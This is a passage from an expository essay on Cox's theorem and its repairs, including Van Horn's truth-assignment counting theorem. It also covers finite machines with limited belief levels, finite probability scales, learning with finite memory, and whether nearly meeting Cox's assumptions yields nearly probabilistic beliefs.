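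Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, agree with the spirit of the lattice approach but call it "a conceptual programme rather than a proved theorem". Their own result assumes additive measures and addresses a different question, which is how to choose one that fits new constraints. They show that if the answer must not depend on how one formulates the problem, one has to minimize a divergence, a measure of how far the new assignment lies from a reference one.

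Surace's *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (2026) makes the need for larger problems an explicit principle. It considers only finite Boolean algebras but treats each as part of a larger one, with values that must agree wherever the two overlap. Another of its principles is that the values of all but one statement in an algebra must determine the value of the last. Surace proves that the values are then additive on some scale, though they may still be negative or even complex, like the quasi-probabilities physicists use in quantum theory. To get ordinary probability, he requires that the assignment still work when restricted to part of the algebra. Weights of 1, −1 and 1, for example, add up to 1 but fail this requirement, because the first two add up to 0 and so cannot be rescaled to add up to 1.

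### Counting truth assignments

Hardy's theorem concerns whether one can divide the cases into equally credible pieces. Van Horn's 2017 theorem, discussed earlier with the example of life near Sirius, specifies those pieces.

Van Horn's result grew out of work by Clayton and Waddington, who wanted to prove density and strict increase from more intuitive assumptions. Their proof solves no functional equations. For problems they call N-urns, in which exactly one of N symmetric possibilities is true, it yields the old rule that probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases. Van Horn counts eleven assumptions in their argument. He discovered how to turn every problem stated in propositional logic into an N-urn, which let him replace the eleven assumptions with four.

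In Van Horn's theorem, Bel(A|X) has exactly two inputs, a query A and a premise X, both of them logical formulas. The premise must contain everything relevant. He compares Bel to a computer function that receives two formulas as text and has no other source of information. Stated exactly, the four requirements are:

1. Equivalence. If X and Y are logically equivalent, and A and B are equivalent given X, then Bel(A|X) = Bel(B|Y).
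2. New definitions. If the symbol s appears nowhere in A, X or E, then adding "s is true exactly when E is true" to the premise leaves Bel(A|X) unchanged.
3. Irrelevant information. If Y can be true and shares no symbols with A or X, then Bel(A|Y and X) = Bel(A|X).
4. Strict order. If A implies B given X, but B doesn't imply A, then Bel(A|X) is less than Bel(B|X).

Ordinary deduction has a matching property in each case. For instance, defining a new abbreviation never lets one prove anything new about the old terms. Van Horn assumes nothing about F or S, and doesn't even assume that beliefs are numbers. He proves that one can match belief values one-to-one with the rational numbers from 0 to 1, preserving their order, so that the belief in A given X becomes

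(number of truth assignments that satisfy both A and X) / (number that satisfy X)

where a truth assignment marks each elementary symbol as true or false.

If the premise is "A or B" and the query is A, three assignments satisfy the premise: both are true, only A is true, or only B is true. A is true in two of them, so the belief in A is 2/3. The proof derives this value in stages.

Let t₁ be "A and B", t₂ be "A and not B", and t₃ be "B and not A". Adding these definitions doesn't change the belief in A. They make A equivalent to "t₁ or t₂", so the belief in A equals the belief in "t₁ or t₂".

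The next step is to replace the old premise and the three definitions with an equivalent premise, which says that exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true, that A is true exactly when t₁ or t₂ is, and that B is true exactly when t₁ or t₃ is. A and B occur only in their own definitions, so deleting those definitions doesn't change the belief. The remaining belief is in "t₁ or t₂" given that exactly one of three symbols is true, and it depends on the original claims only through the numbers 2 and 3.

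The belief then depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, because irrelevant information must leave it unchanged. If the query holds in two cases out of three, adding the premise that exactly one of two unrelated symbols is true splits each case in two, so the query now holds in four cases out of six. Two out of three and four out of six must therefore count as the same belief.

Finally, strict order ensures that different ratios get different degrees of belief. For example, 2/3 and 3/5 are ten and nine cases out of fifteen. The claim that one of the first nine symbols is true implies that one of the first ten is, but not the other way round, so 3/5 must be the lower degree of belief. The product rule then follows by arithmetic. If n assignments satisfy X, k of those also satisfy B, and m of those k also satisfy A, then m/n = (k/n) × (m/k).

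Van Horn notes that the three-level assignment meets the first three requirements but fails strict order. Any other assignment with finitely many levels also fails strict order, because a list of ever weaker claims can contain more claims than there are levels.

To apply the theorem to Halpern's draw, the premise must include the tickets. If the premise is only that w10, w11 or w12 won, each gets 1/3. With a symbol for every ticket, w10 wins in 3 × 10^18 of 19 × 10^18 cases. In the third group, w7 wins in 3 × 10^8 of 19 × 10^8 cases. The requirement about irrelevant information forces the beliefs about w10 and w7 to be equal, but the reasoner sets one slightly lower. Van Horn thinks much of the controversy over Halpern's example arose from an unstated disagreement about whether one belief function applies to every domain. Halpern allows a separate function for each.

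### Where uneven beliefs come from

Cox's theorem does not determine starting beliefs, but Van Horn's theorem does. Its requirements of equivalence and new definitions together imply that one can rename symbols, or swap a symbol with its denial throughout, without changing any belief. An elementary claim and its denial are therefore equally credible when there is no premise, so each gets probability 1/2.

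This is consistent with Cox's argument about the king of spades. The fact that a king of spades is a spade is information that belongs in the premise. If it is the only premise, "king of spades" gets a probability of 1/3 and "spade" gets 2/3. If the premise lists all 52 cards and says that exactly one was drawn, they get 1/52 and 1/4.

Information that looks irrelevant can matter in the same way, as Van Horn shows with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Three boxes, each with two drawers, stand in a row in unknown order. One has a gold coin in each drawer, another has a silver coin in each, and the third has one of each. You open the first drawer of the middle box and find gold. The correct probability that its other drawer holds gold is 2/3, but a premise that describes only the middle box seems to give 1/2, because that box is either the gold one or the mixed one. If the premise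 describes all three boxes, six assignments of coins to drawers remain, and the other drawer holds gold in four of them. Those four have the gold box in the middle, with the mixed box first or third and its gold coin in either drawer. The remaining two have the mixed box in the middle, where the coin you saw settles which drawer holds its gold, so only the order of the other two boxes can vary.

Most practical problems need unequal probabilities, which one can get by adding hidden cases. For example, rain has a probability of 0.3 if the premise is that exactly one of ten weather states holds and that it rains in three of them. The same method can give any rational probability.

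Learning from experience also needs hidden cases. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected equal weights for truth assignments because they meant "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations". Under equal weights, if x₁ to x₁₁ are unrelated symbols, learning that the first ten are true leaves the probability of the eleventh at 1/2. Carnap preferred a rule on which a long run of successes makes another success more probable. That rule violates the requirement about irrelevant information, because no premise connects the eleven claims.

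Van Horn replies that the connection should be in the premise. For example, suppose someone takes one of three coins: one with two tails, one with a tail and a head, and one with two heads. Two tosses give twelve cases, since there are three coins and either side can land up on each toss. The first toss is heads in six of these cases, and both tosses are heads in five. So the probability of heads on the second toss is 1/2 before any tosses and 5/6 after the first lands heads. With more coins and more finely spaced biases, the same construction approximates Carnap's own rule as closely as one likes.

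The reply is sound, but it weakens the claim that the theorem determines actual beliefs. The theorem determines them only relative to a premise, so choosing starting probabilities becomes a matter of choosing premises, and someone who wants a different number can add hidden cases until she gets it. The count of ten weather states supports her belief if the states describe something she knows. But if she invented them to produce 0.3, she already held that belief, and the theorem gave her only a way to write it down.

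### The need for unlimited symbols

Each problem in Van Horn's theorem is finite, but the theorem relies on an infinite supply of symbols. Turning a premise with n satisfying assignments into an urn takes n new symbols, and comparing two ratios may take many more. Van Horn argues that declaring a small vocabulary does not avoid this requirement. Ordinary logic always allows defining another term or setting two unrelated problems side by side, so he considers a ban on doing so artificial.

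This is a better defence than the one for adding coin tosses, because the requirements about definitions and irrelevant information only protect beliefs the reasoner already has. But strict order requires more, since to compare 2/3 with 3/5 she must rank claims about fifteen new symbols and keep them all distinct. Halpern's complaints therefore still apply, both that the reasoner must consider events she never wanted to consider and that these theorems exclude finitely many levels of belief.

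To extend the result to infinite domains, Van Horn follows Jaynes in treating an infinite problem as the limit of finite ones. For instance, suppose x and y are unknown numbers between 0 and 1, and y is less than x². To find the probability that y is also less than (1 − x)², one can divide the unit square into a grid and calculate what fraction of the cells where y < x² also have y < (1 − x)². As the grid gets finer, this fraction approaches 1/4. Van Horn proves that suitable finite approximations exist for a large class of such problems, but says that unbounded quantities still need a separate treatment.

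The table compares these repairs with the ones that add propositions. The last column lists what each repair uses beyond a single finite set of beliefs.

| Repair | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Beyond the finite set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | F continuous and strictly increasing, S decreasing, density | Probability on some scale | Infinitely many cases |
| Halpern, extended domain or family of domains | Paris's conditions, with density in the extension or across the family | Probability on one shared scale | Coin tosses or other domains |
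| Van Horn's 2003 tutorial | F continuous and strictly increasing, S never increasing, universality | Probability on some scale | Varying states of information |
| Terenin and Draper | F and S exist, sequential continuity, consistent extension | Countably additive probability, but the proof fails and they withdrew it | Repetitions |
| Halpern, Theorem 3 | Paris's conditions without density, equations for F and S at all numbers | Probability on some scale | Values that no belief takes |
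| Friedman | F and S exist, essentially all beliefs distinct | Probability on some scale (conjecture) | Nothing |
| Arnborg and Sjödin | Strictly increasing F and G, decreasing S, refinability, closedness | Probability, possibly with infinitesimals | New subcases |
| Dupré and Tipler | Strong rescaling, order, Cox's axiom for quantities | Probability on the given scale | A constant for every real number |
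| Hardy | Strict order, relative complements, divisibility | Some probability respects the ordering | Finer cases |
| Knuth and Skilling | Strict order and lattice symmetries | Sum and product rules | Larger lattices |
| Surace | Agreement between smaller and larger algebras, other principles | Additive values, and probability if restriction preserves them | Larger algebras |
| Clayton and Waddington | Eleven assumptions, including invariance under renaming | Cox's conclusion, with density and strict increase proved | Enough propositions for density |
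| Van Horn, 2017 | Equivalence, new definitions, irrelevant information, strict order | Belief equals a share of truth assignments | Unlimited new symbols |

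## Machines with finitely many states

Van Horn's 2017 theorem requires an unlimited supply of symbols, and most of the other repairs also require something unlimited. Real machines are finite, however large. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has a finite number of possible memory states, though writing out that number would take about 40 billion digits. A machine that has to hold its degrees of belief in memory can therefore have only finitely many belief levels.

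Whether such a machine meets Cox's assumptions also depends on what counts as its Bel(A|X). The designers of Jaynes's imaginary robot decide which numbers are its beliefs, but for other machines there are several candidates.

### What counts as a machine's belief

The simplest candidate for a machine's belief is a stored number. A weather program may keep 0.3 in a memory location that its programmers labelled "rain tomorrow". But the label is the programmers' choice, and if nothing the program does depends on the number, there is little reason to call it a belief.

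One could instead judge a machine's beliefs by its own reports. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes how to train language models to state their confidence, either as a whole percentage from 0 to 100 or on a scale of ten evenly spaced levels. By this measure, a model trained this way has at most 101 belief levels. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats reports as estimates of an underlying degree of belief, and cites Cox's theorem to justify modelling that belief as a probability. The theorem justifies this only if the underlying beliefs meet its conditions.

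Choices are another kind of evidence. Aleliunas (2013), in *A Summary of A New Normative Theory of Probabilistic Logic*, argues that one can analyse any device that makes decisions as if it acted on statistical knowledge and preferences, whether or not either can be found inside it. Suppose a trading program will pay up to 40 for a promise of 100 if it rains. Its choices fit a probability of rain of 0.4, but they fit equally well with a probability of 0.8 and a preference that values money on rainy days a sixth as much as money on dry ones.

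According to *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the probabilities that a language model states for its choices also differ from those its actual choices imply. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that models' choices vary as if they depended on a hidden degree of belief, though not necessarily one held as a probability. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that current experiments may fail to measure such beliefs even if they exist.

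### Reading beliefs into internal states

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a mathematical test for treating a machine's internal states as beliefs. An observer assigns to each state y a probability distribution over some hypotheses, written b(h|y), and assumes a chance m(s|h) of each input s under each hypothesis h. In the simplest case, the true hypothesis never changes. The interpretation is consistent if the assigned beliefs always change as Bayes' theorem requires. That is, if input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, then for every h

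b(h|y) × m(s|h) = b(s|y) × b(h|y′)

where b(s|y) is the average of the chances m(s|h), weighted by the beliefs b(h|y).

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for each head and down by one for each tail. An observer can interpret it as reasoning about a coin whose chance of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4. Each head triples the odds on the first hypothesis and each tail divides them by three, so at count k the belief in that hypothesis is 3^k/(1 + 3^k). This is 1/2 at count 0, 3/4 at count 1 and 9/10 at count 2. If a tail takes the counter from 1 to 0, the left side of the equation is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. The overall chance of a tail at count 1 is 3/8, so the right side is 3/8 × 1/2, which is also 3/16.

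The same counter has other consistent interpretations. If the observer assumes chances of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the belief at count 1 is 0.6, and the equation still holds at every step. The mechanism does not determine whether its degree of belief at count 1 is 0.75 or 0.6. Virgo and colleagues accept this but leave open whether wider facts, such as a designer's intention, could favour one interpretation.

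These interpretations assume probabilities from the start, so finding one doesn't support Cox's conclusion. They can still help show whether a finite machine can be an exact Bayesian reasoner. Suppose the counter can't go above 3. At 3, another head doesn't change the counter, but Bayes' theorem requires the odds to triple. Only odds of zero or infinity stay the same when tripled, so this state would have to represent complete certainty. No number of tails can undo certainty, so every other state would have to represent the same certainty. The argument extends to any finite machine that receives inconclusive evidence about a fixed fact, because a long enough run of heads would require more distinct odds than the machine has states.

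Finite machines can pass the test in other cases. Virgo and colleagues describe a three-state machine that starts undecided between two hypotheses and becomes certain after one input, because the assumed evidence is conclusive. A finite machine can also pass when the world changes. If someone tosses a fair coin before each report, and reports are right three times in four, a machine that remembers only the latest report can consistently have beliefs of 3/4 and 1/4 about the latest toss.

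An even weaker notion of belief applies to almost anything. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) assign each internal state a set of possibilities, without probabilities. After an input, the new set must include every possibility still open, but it may include others, which allows for forgetting. They prove that an observer can interpret any device this way if, from a suitable start, it keeps itself or its surroundings within some desired range. A claim is certain if it holds for every possibility in the set, impossible if it holds for none, and undecided otherwise, so these beliefs are equivalent to the three-level assignment.

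The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues agree that one needn't take this interpretation seriously, and stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the device. For systems that also act, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a test for whether their actions are optimal given the beliefs and goals assigned to them, but *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) finds that the same behaviour generally permits many such assignments.

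### Why finitely many levels run out

Suppose that we have settled which of a machine's features are its degrees of belief. If its F is strictly increasing, a long enough run of coin tosses will use up all its levels, and so will any other list of unrelated claims. Let each claim have the same degree of belief x, strictly between impossibility and certainty, whatever the truth of the others. The beliefs that the first one, two and three claims are all true should be

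x, F(x, x), F(x, F(x, x))

and so on. Each is lower than the one before, because F(x, y) is less than F(1, y), which is y. None reaches impossibility, because unrelated claims that are each possible could all be true together.

A machine with n levels between impossibility and certainty can therefore follow the sequence for at most n claims. The rule F = min repeats a level from the second claim on, so it works with any number of levels.

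The conflict arises only if the number of unrelated claims is unlimited. For beliefs about one roll of a fair die, thirteen levels are enough, namely the fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators no larger than 6.

How soon a real machine runs out of distinct values depends on how it stores numbers. Suppose it stores probabilities in steps of 1/256. The probability that eight fair coins all land heads is 1/256, but for nine coins it is 1/512, which is halfway between two steps. If the machine rounds down to 0, it represents nine heads as impossible. If it rounds up to 1/256, it gives nine heads the same probability as eight, as though the ninth head were certain.

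Most computers can use double precision, a standard 64-bit format whose smallest positive number is 2^−1074. A run of 1,074 heads from a fair coin therefore has a positive probability, but the probability of a run of 1,075 rounds to 0. The negation rule fails after far fewer tosses, because the format has far fewer numbers close to 1 than close to 0. For 54 tosses, the probability of at least one tail is 1 − 2^−54, which rounds to 1. The negation rule then gives 0 for the probability of no tails, although the format can store the correct value, 2^−54.

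Storing logarithms postpones the problem. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the belief in a run of n heads is −n, and each further coin subtracts 1. Double precision represents every whole number exactly up to 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15. After that many coins, subtracting 1 leaves the stored number unchanged, which amounts to giving the next head a probability of 1.

| Stored number | Longest run of heads it can represent | One more coin |
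|---|---|---|
| Probability in steps of 1/256 | 8 | Rounds to impossible, or to the same value as 8 |
| Probability in double precision | 1,074 | Rounds to impossible |
| Base-2 logarithm in double precision | About 9 × 10^15 | Value stays the same |

If a machine stores the logarithms of probabilities, "and" is easy to compute but "not" is harder, because the machine must calculate the logarithm of 1 − p. If it stores the logarithm of the odds instead, "not" only reverses the sign, but "and" takes more calculation. A programmer could also store exact fractions, but their numerators and denominators would eventually grow large enough to fill the memory.

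### Rounding makes the grouping matter

Rounding can break associativity long before a machine runs out of levels. Suppose a machine combines beliefs by multiplying them and rounds each result to the nearest tenth, and its beliefs in a chain of three claims are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Combining the first two gives 0.64, which rounds to 0.6, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 0.42, which rounds to 0.4. Combining the last two first gives 0.56, which also rounds to 0.6, but multiplying that by 0.8 gives 0.48, which rounds to 0.5.

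(0.8 × 0.8) × 0.7 → 0.4

0.8 × (0.8 × 0.7) → 0.5

The machine can reach two different degrees of belief in the same proposition. Its rule also isn't strictly increasing, because the machine gets the same result for 0.8 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.7. Always multiplying in a fixed order would leave one answer for the three claims together, but that answer would still differ from the one F gives for the other grouping. No choice of order therefore makes the beliefs fully satisfy Cox's equation.

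Double precision has the same fault on a tiny scale. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 and then by 0.3 gives a result about one part in 7 × 10^15 larger than multiplying 0.1 by the product of 0.2 and 0.3. As in Halpern's prize draw, the beliefs are almost exactly probabilities but break a rule that probabilities obey.

### Finite scales that keep the rules exactly

One could design a finite scale on which the rules hold exactly, instead of rounding real numbers. In the late 1980s, Aleliunas worked out axioms for belief values that needn't be numbers. The axioms require a product for "and", an inverse for "not", and a way to divide, so that if p is no higher than q, then some r satisfies p = r × q. Two claims can be jointly impossible only if one is impossible by itself or given the other. For any three values, some permitted assignment must also make them occur together along a chain of claims. This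 last requirement is similar to Van Horn's universality requirement, and it makes the product associative for every value on the scale.

According to Aleliunas's Tar-Pit Theorem, such values must behave like ordinary probabilities exactly when every pair of values is comparable and the scale is Archimedean. A scale is Archimedean if multiplying any value below certainty by itself enough times takes it below any chosen value above impossibility. A finite scale with intermediate values can't meet this condition, because only impossibility lies below its lowest value above impossibility, and products of possible values never reach impossibility. Aleliunas therefore answers "not always" to the question of whether belief values must be like the real numbers.

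Xiang, Beddoes and Poole (2013), in *Can Uncertainty Management Be Realized In A Finite Totally Ordered Probability Algebra?*, studied the finite scales that meet Aleliunas's axioms and rank every pair of values. They were building a program to help interpret recordings of brain activity, and the medical experts they consulted described uncertainty with a few terms like "likely" and "possibly" instead of numbers.

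They prove that the number of levels fixes the rule for "not", which turns the scale upside down. The rule for "and" depends only on which levels are idempotent, meaning that combining the level with itself returns the same level. Certainty and impossibility are always idempotent. So is the lowest level above impossibility, because its product with itself can't be higher and isn't allowed to be impossible. Each of the other n − 3 levels may or may not be idempotent, which gives 2^(n−3) scales with n levels. With three levels there is only the three-level assignment. With "certain", "likely", "unlikely" and "impossible" there are two scales, which differ in whether two unrelated likely claims are likely or unlikely to be true together.

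A nine-level scale illustrates the drawbacks of keeping the rules exactly. The levels run from 1 for certain to 9 for impossible. Heads on a fair coin must be at level 5, the only level that negation leaves unchanged. The table applies their rule to runs of heads on three of the 64 possible scales.

| Heads in a row | Every level idempotent | Only 1, 8 and 9 idempotent | Only 1, 4, 8 and 9 idempotent |
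|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The last column distinguishes as many runs as nine levels allow, but it handles other claims badly. Level 4 represents a claim more likely than heads. Combining that claim with a coin toss gives level 5, as if the claim were certain.

Bayes' theorem requires division, which causes further trouble. If every level is idempotent, dividing a lower level by a higher one returns the lower one, so the probability of the evidence has no effect on the result. Xiang and colleagues call this defect denominator-indifference. Dividing a level by itself can give any level from there up to certainty, because multiplying any of them by the original level returns the original level. They call this ambiguity-generation. With fewer idempotent levels, denominator-indifference becomes less common, but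 calculations reach the ambiguous levels more often.

They also argue that adding levels doesn't help, because their measure of ambiguity rises towards 1 as the scale grows. But this measure is the average number of surplus levels in the answer to a division, and one surplus level in a hundred is less vague than one in eight. The middle column of the table supports their view better, because on scales of that type with an odd number of levels, two heads in a row get the lowest possible level however many levels there are.

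Xiang and colleagues programmed all 32 scales with eight levels and tested them on a small diagnosis problem. A fire can cause smoke and set off an alarm, but tampering can also set off the alarm. With ordinary probabilities, the chance of fire is 0.48 given smoke, 0.37 given the alarm, and 0.98 given both. On 24 of the scales, observing both made fire no more credible than observing either alone. On the other eight, the result for fire given both was a range covering at least half the scale.

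They conjectured that no useful way of managing uncertainty is possible "in a finite setting". This is wrong as a general statement, because computers routinely do useful probability calculations in double precision, which has finitely many numbers. Double-precision arithmetic avoids the defects of these scales by breaking Aleliunas's axioms, since rounded multiplication isn't associative and two tiny positive numbers can have a product of 0. The results still show that a finite scale can express little if it must satisfy those axioms exactly.

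### Learning with a finite memory

A machine that learns from a long series of observations must store what it has learned, so limited memory restricts it even if it never combines claims with "and". Hellman and Cover (1970) calculated the size of this restriction in *Learning with Finite Memory*. Their machine has S internal states and must guess which of two known sources is producing an endless series of independent observations. After each observation it may change state, possibly at random, and its current state determines its guess.

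Take the coin whose chance of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4, with both equally likely at the start. An observer who remembers the difference between the numbers of heads and tails will eventually identify the coin with as much confidence as she likes. A machine with S states can't. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, give the smallest achievable long-run error as

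1/(1 + γ^((S−1)/2))

Each observation has a ratio of its probability under one source to its probability under the other, and γ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. For this coin, the ratios are 3 and 1/3, so γ is 9 and the error is 1/(1 + 3^(S−1)). The error is 1/4 with two states, 1/10 with three and 1/28 with four. An ideal counter would assign these same probabilities to the less likely source when heads lead by one, two and three.

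The proof also counts steps. It ranks the states by how much more often the machine occupies them under one source than under the other. This ratio can change by a factor of at most γ between neighbouring states, so S states can cover a total factor of at most γ^(S−1), which limits how well any guessing rule can separate the two sources.

An ordinary four-state counter, which moves up for heads and down for tails and stays put when it can't go further, has an error of 1/10. The minimum is 1/28, or about 0.0357. Hellman and Cover get closer to it by changing what happens in the two end states, where contrary evidence now moves the machine only with a small probability δ. The machine then spends most of its time in the end states, where its guesses are most reliable. With δ = 0.01, the error is about 0.0366. Smaller values of δ bring it closer to the minimum, but in general no machine reaches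 the minimum exactly.

If one source is much more probable at the start, limited memory can make evidence useless. When γ = 9 and the starting odds exceed 9 to 1, no two-state machine does better than always guessing the initially more probable source, however many tosses it processes.

These results depend on randomness. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that for any number of states, there are problems on which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomized machine with two states is almost always right. An external clock would help even more, because three states are enough to make the error as small as one likes if the machine's rules can depend on the time. Berg and colleagues exclude such machines because a clock also needs memory, and an unlimited amount of it over an endless series.

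Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, show that the limits still hold when an adversary chooses each observation's distribution from a set that depends on the true hypothesis. They find the minimum error up to the difference one extra state would make. If the coin's chance of heads can vary between 0.7 and 0.8 under one hypothesis and between 0.2 and 0.3 under the other, the worst case is when it stays at 0.7 under the first and 0.3 under the second.

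None of these machines can be an exact Bayesian reasoner about the original coin, because they have finitely many states and receive inconclusive evidence about a fixed fact. But one can still assign sensible beliefs to their states. After the four-state machine has run for a long time, the probability that the coin favours heads is 1/28 given that the machine is in its lowest state, and 1/4, 3/4 and 27/28 for the successively higher states. At any one moment, these beliefs obey the rules of probability.

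The assigned beliefs don't change as Bayes' theorem requires. If the machine is in the third state and the coin lands heads, the probability should rise from 3/4 to 9/10, but the machine moves to the fourth state, where the assigned belief is 27/28. That state doesn't record whether the machine has just arrived or has stayed there through many tosses, and 27/28 is the right average over both cases. The machine therefore violates conditionalization, a principle about how beliefs change over time that Cox's theorem doesn't cover.

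## Whether nearly meeting the assumptions gives nearly probabilistic beliefs

A machine that rounds its numbers breaks Cox's conditions, but often only by a tiny amount. Cox's theorem doesn't imply that such a machine's beliefs are almost probabilities, because the theorem's assumptions and conclusion are both exact. An approximate version would have to show that small violations of the assumptions cause only small departures from probability.

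To state this precisely, let F and S meet the usual conditions, and suppose that a reasoner's beliefs follow them up to an error ε:

|Bel(A and B|X) − F(Bel(A|B and X), Bel(B|X))| ≤ ε

|Bel(not A|X) − S(Bel(A|X))| ≤ ε

Is there a rescaling p and a single probability distribution Pr such that, for every A and X,

|p(Bel(A|X)) − Pr(A|X)| ≤ δ(ε)

where δ(ε) shrinks to 0 as ε does? The bound also shouldn't grow with the number of possible cases, or it would be useless for large systems.

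The answer depends on how the reasoner fails to meet the assumptions. She may make small errors everywhere, follow the rules exactly but have too few propositions for the proof to work, or use a rule for "and" that is not strictly increasing.

### Exact rules, too few propositions

The reasoner in Halpern's prize draw follows her rules exactly, so ε is 0, yet no rescaling turns her beliefs into probabilities. However, each of her beliefs is within 10^-18 of a true probability.

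Halpern conjectured that this is typical, and that every belief function meeting Cox's conditions is in some sense "close" to one isomorphic to probability. He didn't know exactly how to define "close", or how interesting these functions are in practice. The conjecture still appears to be open.

An informal argument makes it plausible that nearly meeting the assumptions gives nearly probabilistic beliefs, at least for systems that have beliefs about many independent random bits, such as coin tosses. Each extra bit adds belief values, so the triples of values for which logic forces F to be associative form a finer grid. Between grid points F can still fail to be associative, but if it is smooth enough, it can't fail by much. Engineers reason in the same way when they measure a temperature every minute and assume that it didn't swing widely between readings.

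Part of this argument can be quantified. Suppose that changing one input of F changes the output by at most the same amount, as with multiplication. Suppose also that the reasoner has the usual beliefs about three batches of ten fair coin tosses, so that almost any three values lie within 1/2,048 of three that occur together. Replacing the original values with these nearby ones changes each side of the associativity equation by at most 3/2,048. The two sides are equal at the nearby values, so at the original values they differ by at most 6/2,048, or about 0.003. With twenty tosses in each batch, the difference is at most about 0.000003.

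A full proof would also have to limit how steeply F and S can change, since a function can be infinitely differentiable and still very steep. It would then have to show that a nearly associative F is nearly multiplication on some scale, and deal with the equations for S. The reasoner's beliefs also have to reflect the random bits, and in the three-level assignment they don't.

### When the rule for "and" is not strictly increasing

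The three-level assignment, which gives every undecided claim 1/2, also follows exact rules, with F = min and S(x) = 1 − x, but it is not close to any probability distribution, even after rescaling. Suppose again that a ring is in one of three rooms. Under any probability distribution, at least one room has a probability of 1/3 or less of containing the ring, and so a probability of 2/3 or more of not containing it. The assignment gives these two claims the same belief, and any rescaling sends them to the same number. That number must differ from at least one of the two probabilities by at least 1/6.

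With n rooms, the smallest possible error is 1/2 − 1/n, which is 0.49 for 100 rooms. A person could do almost as well by ignoring her beliefs and answering 1/2 to every question, since 1/2 is never more than 1/2 away from the truth.

An approximate theorem that kept the requirement that F be strictly increasing would still not exclude this case. Suppose a forecaster has ordinary probabilities but reports them on a strange scale. She converts each probability to odds, takes the hundredth root, and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. A probability of 1/2 stays at 1/2, but 1/4 becomes about 0.497, and one in a million becomes about 0.466. Her reports are isomorphic to probability, so her F is continuous, strictly increasing and associative for all values, and her S is 1 − x.

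On the three-level assignment, the forecaster's F gives the same result as min when either input is 0 or 1. When both are 1/2, it gives about 0.497 instead of 1/2. The assignment therefore follows an acceptable F with an error of less than 0.003. If the forecaster takes thousandth roots instead, the error falls below 0.0003, and higher roots make it as small as one likes. The assignment's distance from probability stays at 1/6 or more even as the error shrinks.

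So nearly meeting the assumptions does not always give nearly probabilistic beliefs, because no δ(ε) that shrinks to 0 works for every F that meets Cox's conditions. An approximate theorem must require F to increase at some minimum rate, so that small errors can't cancel the increase. On the forecaster's scale, lowering one input from certainty to 1/2 while the other stays at 1/2 lowers the output by less than 0.003, so an error of that size is enough to cancel the change.

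The same example shows why Halpern's conjecture needs a careful definition of "close". If the forecaster thinks the three rooms equally likely, all her reports about uncertain claims lie within 0.002 of 1/2. The three-level assignment is then within 0.002 of a belief function that is isomorphic to probability. A definition that measures distance before rescaling would count the assignment as close, and would exclude almost nothing. The distance therefore has to be measured on the probability scale.

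### Small errors everywhere

Mathematicians have studied similar questions for other functional equations. *On the stability of the linear functional equation in a single variable* (2015) explains that an equation has Hyers–Ulam stability if every function that nearly satisfies it lies near an exact solution. Stanislaw Ulam posed the problem, and Donald Hyers solved it for Cauchy's equation, g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y). He showed that if the two sides always differ by at most ε, some exact solution is within ε of g everywhere.

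Hyers's method doubles x repeatedly. Setting y = x shows that g(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of g(x). In the same way, g(4x)/4 is within ε/4 of g(2x)/2, and so on. All these values therefore stay within ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε of g(x). Their limit satisfies the equation exactly, because the error is divided by ever larger numbers.

Degrees of belief can't double forever, so this proof doesn't carry over directly. *Some functional equations related to the characterizations of information measures* (2013) describes a stronger property that some equations have, where a function that nearly satisfies the equation must either be bounded or satisfy it exactly. Beliefs between 0 and 1 are always bounded, so this property doesn't constrain them.

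*On the stability of the modified entropy equation* (2013) contains a stability theorem for a simple associativity equation. If two functions A and B satisfy A(u + v, w) = B(u, v + w) to within ε for all u, v and w, then some function φ of the sum of their arguments is within 2ε of A and within ε of B. But the inner operation in this equation is already addition, whereas in Cox's equation it is the unknown function F itself. The theorem would therefore help only someone who already had the scale that Cox's proof is meant to find.

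If the scale is known, one can do much better. Suppose a reasoner intends her numbers as probabilities, so that F(x, y) = xy and S(x) = 1 − x, and follows both rules within ε. Let A and B exclude each other, and let C be "A or B". By the product rule,

Bel(A|X) is within ε of Bel(A|C and X) × Bel(C|X)

Bel(B|X) is within ε of Bel(B|C and X) × Bel(C|X)

If C is true, B is equivalent to the denial of A, so the two conditional beliefs on the right add up to 1 within ε. Adding the two lines shows that Bel(A|X) + Bel(B|X) is within 3ε of Bel(C|X), so her beliefs nearly satisfy the sum rule.

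Showing that beliefs that nearly obey the sum rule are near a probability takes some work, because adding up a person's beliefs in the individual cases also adds up the errors, and with a million cases these could swamp the result. In 1983 Kalton and Roberts proved that, surprisingly, a better choice of weights avoids this. If a set function obeys the sum rule within Δ, then some exactly additive function is within a constant times Δ of it, and the constant doesn't depend on the number of cases. Their constant was 44.5, and later work reduced it to 38.8. *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) lowered it to about 18.71.

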